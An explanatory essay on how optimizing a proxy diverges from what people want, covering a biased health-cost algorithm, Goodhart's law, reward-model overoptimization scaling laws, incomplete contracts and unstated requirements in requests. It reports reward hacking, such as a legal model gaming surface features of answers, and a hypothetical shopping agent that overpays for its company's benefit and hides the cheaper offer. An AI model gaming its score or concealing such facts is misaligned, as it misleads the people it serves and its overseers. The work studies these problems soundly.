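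To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers measured illness by counting chronic conditions, which is also only a proxy for need.

They then trained three new predictors that differed only in the quantity they predicted, and looked at the patients each one ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

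| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Choosing people by predicted illness instead of predicted cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The group chosen by predicted cost also had 29% fewer chronic illnesses than the group chosen by predicted illness, so the problem with using cost went beyond race.

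Doctors did little to correct the racial bias in the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

Optum, the company that sold the software, replied that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to NBC News's *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. The output was correct in that sense, and the programs did aim partly to save money. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) reanalysed the data and found that hospitals could make the selection fairer without losing accuracy about health. The same test no longer showed this when accuracy meant predicting cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out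 that such programs reduce costs mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, rather than across the board. Total cost is therefore a poor choice of target even for someone who cares about money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index that combined health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The national data extend beyond that centre but still cover only one algorithm.

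New York regulators have since told the company to stop using the algorithm or rebut the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A 2024 federal rule bars health programs from discriminating by race through tools that support decisions about patient care. Programs had to comply by May 2025, though the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* found the government's enforcement plans unclear. After a court struck down other parts of the rule, the federal health department said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

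Hospitals also check their tools more. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated its accuracy and 74% checked it for bias. Most hospitals with such tools use them to identify high-risk outpatients, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, so many of them face the same choice of what to predict. These checks help only if they measure the tool against the right quantity. The 2019 algorithm predicted cost accurately and nearly without bias, so it would have passed both checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that it would have passed a conventional validity test. A newer method, described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, might have revealed the problem earlier. It compares how easily a model can learn from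 each group's data under different candidate quantities. Among high-risk patients, the groups differed when the quantity was cost but not when it was chronic illness.

### Why more optimization can widen the gap

The gap between cost and need existed before anyone wrote the algorithm. A gap can also start small and grow because a system optimizes the proxy. This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. In its usual wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

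Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this must happen. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point raising one means lowering another. A machine receives a proxy that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes and maximizes it within the resource limits. The other attributes may be missing from the proxy because they are hard to measure or because nobody thought of them.

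Under two conditions, the machine eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off:

- For every level of utility, the states of the world that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough before it reaches its minimum.

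It doesn't matter which attributes the proxy omits or how the machine searches. The first condition is also necessary. If it fails, a machine could push some proxy to its limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Suppose an AI system divides 16 hours of engineering work between a program's speed and its security. Each attribute's score is the base-2 logarithm of the hours spent on it, so every doubling of the hours adds one point. The owner values the sum of the two scores, but the system optimizes only a proxy, the speed score.

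| Hours on speed | Hours on security | Speed (proxy) | Security | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2.00 | 3.58 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.58 | 2.00 | 5.58 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| 15.5 | 0.5 | 3.95 | −1.00 | 2.95 |
| 15.94 | 0.06 | 3.99 | −4.00 | −0.01 |

At first the optimization helps, because speed had received too little attention. After the even split, the loss in security outweighs each further gain in speed. Between the fourth row and the last, the speed score rises by less than 0.1 and the total falls by more than 3.9. The speed score can never exceed 4, but the security score can fall indefinitely, so the total can too. Someone watching only the proxy would see it improve throughout, though more and more slowly.

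### Measuring the rise and fall

The theorem does not establish how soon the decline begins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train these models against a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which they prefer. Its score is a proxy for human preference, which is itself an imperfect proxy for quality.

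Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They treated this model's "gold" score as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

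They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model so that it writes higher-scoring responses. To express how far either method had moved from the original model, they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms. The gold score *R*, counted from the original model's average, followed these curves:

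Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α sets how strongly the gold score rises with distance, and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. It would return to zero at about 200 billion responses per prompt. The logarithm in the second formula makes the decline gentler. It also makes the slope infinite at *d* = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds for very small distances.

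The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The larger language model did not overoptimize more than the smaller one, but the experiment compared only two models, both far weaker than current systems.

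The two coefficients plausibly reflect different problems. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so the true score rises less than the proxy. If both are normally distributed, with variances Var(*X*) for the true score and Var(*Z*) for the noise, each extra point of proxy score adds on average Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) points of true score. With equal variances that is half a point, and the true score never falls as the proxy rises.

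Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, since noise alone would not cause one. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They link this effect to β and the noise to α. They also warn that the curves might no longer hold once models can actively manipulate a proxy, which models in 2022 could not do.

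The experiment's gold score is a model's output. The experiment leaves out any mismatch between that score and what people want, so it measures only one of the places where a proxy can go wrong.

### How later work revised the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true score, and the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

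*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods for choosing among finished responses, including best-of-*n*. "Inevitable" is too strong if it suggests that every imperfect proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also goes too far when it treats the 2022 curves as proof of Goodhart's law. The curves are good evidence that overoptimization is common, and the survey documents it across several training methods, but this is not enough to establish a law about all measures.

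The most useful revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for the best attainable gain, which is roughly proportional to

√min{log *M*, *K*}

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL divergence from the original model. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. If *K* is far below log *M*, the developer could gain by optimizing more. If it is far above, more optimization cannot raise the ceiling and risks a decline. The developer should therefore let *K* grow only as fast as log *M*.

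Raising this ceiling takes a lot more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The derivation assumes that the true scores of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, which isn't true of real responses. Even so, the formula fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons with an R² between 97% and 99%. It is consistent with the earlier curves and helps explain where to stop on them.

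### Gaming a score

*Reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, occurs when a model raises its score in a way nobody intended. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers, and separately tracked a true reward. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Every surface feature moved in the rewarded direction until the answers reached the length limit.

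The true reward never improved here, so there was no rise and fall, and the proxy rewarded training that achieved almost nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar case from 2026, in which a prompt change raised a model's "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

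Gaming of this kind is a misfit because the output does meet the criterion. It can arise without deception or planning, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, and adding length or familiar words is often easier than reasoning better about law.

### When the wrong quantity does little harm

A wrong proxy does not by itself show that the result will be terrible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that in a catastrophe, the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. The same caution applies to smaller harms.

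Some wrong proxies are harmless however hard a system optimizes them. If a proxy always overstates the true score by the same amount, it ranks every output correctly, and best-of-*n* will pick the right one. Errors matter only if they favour some outputs over others. But proxies that preserve the correct ranking are rare. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others that a non-trivial proxy is immune to hacking only if it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order as the true reward does.

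The theorem's conditions can also fail. In the example with 16 hours, if each hour were worth one point however many came before it, moving hours from security to speed would leave the total at 16, and optimizing speed would do no damage. If the owner instead reserved at least eight hours for security, the system would stop at the even split, the best available outcome, even though its proxy still ignored security. A minimum standard for one neglected attribute can therefore help more than a better proxy, if someone knows which attribute to protect.

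Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more general protection, in which the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the example, though, all 16 hours are already in use, so the system could not improve anything. They also acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

Optimizing less is often enough. With the made-up coefficients above, picking the best of 10 responses gives 72% of the largest possible gain while using less than 1% of the responses needed to reach the peak. Someone still has to judge where the peak is, and they can't tell from a proxy score that keeps rising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold score for every response. They also tried penalizing the language model for moving away from its original version. In their setup, this worked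 like stopping early and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance, although they suspected that the result depended on their settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports more success with "hedging", or placing less trust in very high proxy scores.

The other remedy is to change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility that a little more of it brings, relative to the resources it uses. At the start of the example, another hour adds about 0.36 points if spent on speed and 0.12 if spent on security, so speed is a good proxy at first. Once each has received eight hours, the sensitivities are equal, and the owner should stop the system or give it a new goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes yields real improvement near the current state,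 as long as the system does not waste resources. Repeated updates extend the improvement if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the system might waste resources, no strategy has a better guarantee than switching it off immediately, which gains nothing.

Language-model developers can do something similar by collecting fresh preferences and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted from their reinforcement-learning formula that splitting a run of total distance *d* into *k* rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to three should help as much as going from three to nine. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the benefit must run out eventually. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank from round to round, but improvement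 began to level off after three rounds, and no method eliminated overoptimization.

Each of these updates requires someone to observe what the current proxy leaves out. The hospital researchers could propose a better quantity because they had records of patients' health as well as their spending, and they stress that choosing a new quantity takes deep knowledge of the field. If they had compared the scores only with later costs, they would have concluded that the algorithm worked.

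## What about considerations the requester never mentioned?

Unlike the patients' health in the hospital study, most of what a request leaves out is not recorded anywhere, and much of it has never occurred to the requester. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have each found reasons to doubt that writing longer requests would fix this.

### Why no request is complete

In 1839 the jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber listed eight things the servant has to work out. For example, the money is for the meat and is not a present, the meat should be the kind the household normally uses for soup, the servant should bring back the change, and he must add nothing harmful to the meat on the way home. Lieber argued that even if the housekeeper spelled out all eight, she would not rule out every misunderstanding, because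 her specifications would themselves need specifying, and at some point she has to rely on common sense and good faith.

English lawyers of the time were trying the alternative, which was to spell everything out. After a boiler explosion on a Thames steamboat killed a fireman in 1838, the coroner's jury described the accident in a sentence of several hundred words that even mentioned the half-bushel of burning cinders and coals. The Court of Queen's Bench still found that the jury had left out the time of the explosion and the time of death. The jury had written that the man "instantly died", but the court did not accept that this gave a date.

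In an example from the philosopher John Searle, a restaurant customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the waiter will not encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets. Searle argued in his 1978 essay *Literal meaning* that a sentence generally has a literal meaning only against a set of background assumptions. *A contextualist challenge*, a discussion of this view, explains that a full list of the assumptions seems impossible because every set brings in more. A kitchen table is red if someone has painted its top red, while a red watermelon is red only on the inside. Whether people would call a half-ripe apple red may depend on which colours of apple they have seen before. Other philosophers reply that sentences do have a meaning independent of context. This dispute matters little to someone giving instructions, because a waiter who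 knew the context-free meaning of the order would still need the assumptions to carry it out.

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to list the conditions for an action to succeed. John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription* (1980). To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A programmer can add more conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another.

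McCarthy proposed that a program should assume nothing is wrong unless the facts imply that something is. Let *A* be the known facts, and let *P*(*x*) mean that *x* prevents the use of the boat. For any property Φ, the program may then conjecture that

(*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x*(Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*))) → ∀*x*(*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

where *A*(Φ) is the list of facts with Φ in place of *P*. In words, suppose Φ satisfies everything the facts require of an obstacle, and everything with property Φ is an obstacle. Then there are no other obstacles. If the facts don't require any obstacle to exist, Φ can be a property that nothing has, and the program concludes that the boat is usable. If someone then adds that the boat leaks, the conclusion no longer follows.

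The method handles unstated conditions without listing them, but McCarthy warns that its conclusions are correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. People seem to do something similar without effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the related puzzle of how anyone can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't.

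A requester's intent can rule out things they never considered. In a short note in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone asks another person to show the children a game, and the other person teaches them to gamble with dice. The first person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether they must have thought of excluding dice when they gave the order. The natural answer is no, yet the objection is fair. The example challenges the idea that the requester has a complete intention and is merely unable to write it all down.

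Intent doesn't settle every case either. Wittgenstein observes that nobody has drawn a boundary around the word "game", though people can draw one for a special purpose. If someone did, Wittgenstein could not accept it as the boundary he had always wanted, because he hadn't wanted one. The word is usable without a boundary, just as "stand roughly there" is a usable instruction. So a parent who objects at once to dice may have no answer ready about a card game played for sweets.

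### Assumed, unknown and unsettled

The requester's reaction to an omission is a good guide to the remedy. If the missing consideration was *assumed*, they took it for granted and will say "of course". If it was *unknown*, they didn't know that it bore on the task and will say "I had no idea". If it is *unsettled*, they have no settled view on it and will need time to think.

Suppose a town council asks an AI system for the cheapest design for a water treatment plant that can supply ten million litres a day. The system has four candidates.

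| Design | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Filter-only | $18 million | Disinfection, corrosion control and a drought reserve |
| Disinfected | $24 million | Corrosion control and a drought reserve |
| Pipe-safe | $25 million | A drought reserve |
| Drought-ready | $31 million | None of these |

The filter-only design is the correct answer to the request as literally worded, but it leaves live bacteria in the water. The council assumed, without saying so, that the water would be drinkable. Anyone who knows what waterworks are for could predict the council's objection, so the remedy is to infer the unstated requirement from shared norms, which requires nothing from the council.

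The cheapest design is now the disinfected one, and its water would pass a test at the plant gate. But water can corrode the pipes it runs through and, if those pipes contain lead, carry it into people's homes. This consideration is *unknown* to the council, which has never heard of corrosion control, so a system could study every speech and vote in the council's history without finding a view on it. The expert, who knows to ask about the pipes, can help by disclosing the problem and explaining that for another $1 million the plant could treat the water so that it dissolves less lead.

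Inference is also enough for an omission this serious and this cheap to fix. Everybody wants to avoid lead poisoning, so a good engineer would include the treatment and mention it afterwards. But new facts often change what people want. If corrosion control cost $15 million, the council might prefer to replace the pipes, and it could only consider that if someone told it about the problem.

The remaining choice, between the pipe-safe and drought-ready designs, is *unsettled*. An engineer can estimate how often a severe drought will come and how long the taps would run dry. Whether preventing that is worth $6 million depends on what else the town would give up, which the council has never discussed. The remedy is for the requester, here the council, to deliberate. A system could predict what the council would decide, and it might be right. But until the council discusses the question, it has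 no view for the prediction to match, and a system that acts on the prediction has made the decision in the council's name.

The instruction to find the cheapest design stays the same throughout this example. The answer changes only because the set of acceptable designs changes.

Each remedy works badly outside its own group. Asking the council whether the water should be drinkable would waste the council's time, and a few hundred such questions would bring back Lieber's endless specifications. Disclosing every technical fact would make the warning about lead easy to miss. McCarthy's method suits assumed conditions but is dangerous with unknown ones, because a program whose facts did not include the lead pipes would conclude that nothing was wrong with the disinfected design.

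Which group an omission belongs to also depends on the requester. If the town's water engineer had written the request, corrosion control would have been an assumed consideration. A system therefore has to judge what the requester knows as well as what they want.

### Why contracts have gaps

Contracts also leave out relevant considerations, and because these omissions cost money, economists and lawyers have studied them closely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this work to AI. It starts with an ideal, the *complete contingent contract* between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. This contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's goals by specifying what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world.

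Writing a complete contract is routinely impossible. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The AI counterpart of a contract is the reward function, the rule that scores a system's actions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so developers should plan for it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models. A complete contract for such a model would have to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output, and there are far too many possible outputs to cover.

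Some gaps in contracts exist because the parties failed to foresee an event, or decided that foreseeing it and drafting a clause would cost more than it was worth. Others concern facts that a court could not verify, which would make a clause about them useless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these to goals that developers do not know how to train a system to pursue.

Leaving a gap can also be the best choice. Parties to a contract who expect to know more later may plan to renegotiate, or to let a court decide with better information. The council could likewise postpone the decision about its drought reserve by building the pipe-safe plant now on a site with room for a reservoir. That only works if the design keeps the option open, and a requester might not think to ask for that.

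Adding clauses to a contract does not always improve it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when only part of a job is easy to measure, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to base their pay on pupils' test scores.

Contract theory also shows that disclosure can fail, because a party who knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet to avoid giving away valuable information. An engineering firm that also replaces pipes might have reasons not to mention the lead. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450. It buys at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller, and the user never learns of the cheaper offer.

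The law requires a human agent to act only for the principal's benefit, and Riedl and Desai want developers to build a comparable loyalty into AI agents. Disclosure depends heavily on that loyalty, since a requester can't ask about a fact they don't know exists.

### How courts fill the gaps

When a contract doesn't address a dispute, a court may supply the missing term. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In a 1917 New York case, Wood had the exclusive right to market the designer Lady Duff-Gordon's wares in return for giving her a share of the profits, but the contract did not oblige him to do anything. Judge Cardozo held that Wood had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts, because the exclusive right and the profit share made little sense otherwise.

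English courts have imagined an *officious bystander* who interrupts the negotiations to suggest a term. If both parties would have answered with an impatient "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract. This test covers only assumed considerations, because a term fails if either party would have said "I had no idea" or "let me think". The Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law, also allows courts to add a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. Under its commentary, judges should first consider what the parties would probably have written, and turn to community standards of fairness only where there was in fact no agreement.

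Arbel and Hoffman sort gaps in contracts in a similar way. The parties may have shared an understanding that seemed too costly to write down, or they may never have thought of the event. They may also have known that they disagreed and left the matter open so that they could sign. A court that fills this last kind of gap takes a side in a disagreement the parties chose not to resolve. The council's indecision about drought is a little different, since one party can be undecided without disagreeing with anybody, but in both cases there is no settled answer to recover.

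Arbel and Hoffman tested how well readers can infer a missing clause from the rest of a contract. They hid one clause in each of three real contracts and asked people and language models to pick its meaning from four options. Lay readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and the models 88%. The models still scored 68% when they saw only the contract's title, so much of their success came from knowing the usual terms of such deals. On 119 other contracts, six models averaged 87%. By a rough, AI-assisted classification, they scored about 94% when the hidden clause matched the usual commercial or legal default and about 60% when it departed from that default.

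These results are encouraging for assumed considerations, but they don't extend to unknown or unsettled ones, because the parties had thought of every hidden clause and agreed on it. All six models missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. So when a requester wants something unusual, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first has guessed the intention correctly.

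### What an AI agent would need

Most gaps never reach a court, because the people doing the work fill them as they go. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot ignores it, because it gets a reward for each box and no penalty for breaking the vase. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, expecting otherwise to pay for the damage, lose the job or a good reputation, or at least feel ashamed. These expectations in effect add an implied term about vases to the contract.

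A developer could add a penalty for broken vases, or a general one for disturbing the surroundings. But the boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case a broken vase wouldn't matter. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that building in all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

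Instead, they argue, an agent needs to be able to predict how the people around it would judge an action that its instructions don't cover. It must also treat a bad judgement as a cost, as people do when they feel guilt. One could write the agent's goal as

*R*(*a*) − λ*W*(*a*, *c*)

where *R*(*a*) is the stated reward for action *a*, *W*(*a*, *c*) is how wrong the community would consider that action in context *c*, and λ is the weight of that judgement against the reward. For the ordinary vase, *W* is high and the robot goes around. When the patients are waiting and nobody minds about the vase, *W* is close to zero.

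This is a different task from learning what one person wants. The council might not care what its plant discharges into the river, but the next town downstream does, and a human engineer would take that into account without instructions from either. Somebody also has to choose λ in the formula, and *W* has no definite value to predict where a community is divided or has never faced the question. Tests can measure how well current models infer unstated requirements, but even a perfect score would cover only the questions on which people already have a view.

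### The objection from ordinary work

Engineers, lawyers and builders work from incomplete instructions every day, and their clients mostly get what they need. A system that knows more than these professionals might therefore do better.

Riedl and Desai explain that under the law of agency, a human agent has *implied authority* to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent told to send a document overnight may choose the carrier. If the principal sets a $100 limit and a 10 a.m. deadline, the agent may reasonably pay $95 for one carrier when a $75 carrier has been having problems. An agent who spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50.

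This arrangement works because agents share their principals' norms, are liable for what they do, and have roughly the options their principals expect. An AI system may meet none of these conditions, but some of these differences are more serious than others.

The argument about norms is much weaker now than it was in 2018, when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about robots that had no information about vases. Language models learn from a vast amount of writing about what people expect of each other, and in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment they predicted commercial expectations better than lawyers did.

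Liability is harder to replace. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, which software cannot. They mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Courts could make the bot's developer or operator pay, which would give that company a reason to prevent such purchases, and training can teach a system to avoid what people condemn. Both substitutes depend on somebody noticing that the result doesn't fit the requester's needs. Human liability does too, but it also gives an engineer who suspects a problem with the pipes a personal reason to speak up before anyone else notices.

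The strongest part of the reply is that a human professional chooses among methods that other people also know and could use, and clients have had a long time to learn what to rule out.

### Options that nobody had to exclude

In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of his paper, McCarthy imagines giving someone an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The solver suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the solver, whom he calls an inventive dunce, proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse.

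The suggestions are silly because the solver doesn't have a helicopter. If the solver had one, the same suggestions would be serious, and it would start to matter that the puzzle never mentioned helicopters. McCarthy makes the related point that a person can safely infer that a puzzle contains no objects besides those mentioned, but on a real river bank the same conclusion is only a conjecture.

Contracts, laws and professional codes grow largely out of past disputes, so they mostly cover things that people have been able to do. No council tells its engineers not to redesign the bacteria in the river, because none of the engineers it has dealt with could have done so.

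A wide search makes such gaps more likely to matter, even if they are rare. Suppose that one design in 10,000 meets the stated criterion by doing something that no rule or custom has addressed. An engineer who compared 20 random designs would have a 0.2% chance of finding one like this. A system that compared 100,000 random designs would almost certainly find one, and would find ten on average. A human engineer's actual chance is even smaller than 0.2%, because engineers start from what other towns have built.

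The system then chooses the cheapest design. Ignoring a constraint often saves money, so this choice favours designs that ignore constraints the requester never mentioned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes the same danger for a fixed list of attributes. Here the list grows, because new options affect things that no earlier option could.

The system might propose releasing an engineered microbe upstream that would clean the river so well that a small $9 million plant would be enough. Shared norms give some guidance, since most people would object if a town released a new organism without asking anyone, and a system that understands norms well would expect that. But those norms don't settle whether a carefully tested release would be acceptable. There may be no human expert who knows what the microbe would do to the river over fifty years. If anyone can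 tell the council, it is the system, and the council would have no experienced engineer to check the answer. The council also has no view on whether one town should be allowed to permanently change a river that others share, and it isn't clear that the decision belongs to one council.

When a design is familiar, an AI can infer most of what the request leaves out without taking any of the requester's time. Unfamiliar designs depend much more on disclosure and deliberation, and deliberation takes as long as it did before.

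The council could instead ask for a type of design that other towns already use. This would restore much of the protection that clients get from human professionals, and it is probably the right request for drinking water. But it would also give up much of the reason for using a system that can find what engineers can't. As a compromise, the council could let the system search freely but require it to flag every design that relies on something unprecedented and explain what that design would change. The council would then depend on the system to recognize which of its ideas are unprecedented and to mention the consequences the council would care about.

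## Do more capable models work out what was meant?

An AI system that knows what people usually want can fill many of the gaps in a request. If models keep getting better at this, most answers to the wrong question might disappear without anyone writing better criteria. Tests of finished work give this some support, but models in those tests also miss things that an experienced colleague would take for granted.

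### The case for optimism

The text that language models learn from is full of people asking for things, misunderstanding each other and explaining what they meant. Training on people's preferences then favours answers that deal with the actual problem. Both stages reward a model for looking past the literal wording of a request, which may partly explain why models beat lawyers in Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment.

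Models can also do a lot with a vague request. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 for "the most impressive thing I can share with people when you launch". The request said that the result should fit in a blog post, grab people quickly and have a visceral impact, but left the subject and form open. On the first attempt, the model produced a video with a twist ending, which Mollick rated at about the level of a human expert. This was a single demonstration, and Mollick both made the request and judged the result. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless the model had a good idea of what the request was for.

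The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of results that are at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index first came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. That sixfold rise is fast, though it came partly from better supporting software, and most projects still fell short of the professional's work.

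Many older findings about what models can't do also hold less well for newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning the effect had largely disappeared, and another 34% as much weaker. If failing to see what someone meant is a weakness of this sort, it should disappear as models improve.

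In the same study, though, most of the findings that no longer held were failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations. Those that persisted or grew stronger mostly concerned models' preferences and judgement. Working out what someone meant takes knowledge and reasoning, which have improved quickly, but it also takes judgement about what matters, so greater capability may not be enough.

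### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to look for misfits because a large project usually has both automatic tests and *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes to accept. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the tests, which people had written to go with their own solutions. It passed them in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to *merge*, or add to the project, as it stood.

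Four of those 15 changes had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other code quality problems. One also had a fault in its core function. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each change acceptable. The original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task.

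The agent never saw the tests, so the written task is best treated as the stated criterion. The faulty core function is then an ordinary error that the tests missed. The missing documentation is closer to a misfit, because the code did what the task described but left out something these projects expect of every contribution. An experienced contributor would have assumed that documentation was required, and the agent could have too, since both projects are well documented and full of examples. Four changes are far too few to show how common each problem is, and smaller projects often have lower standards.

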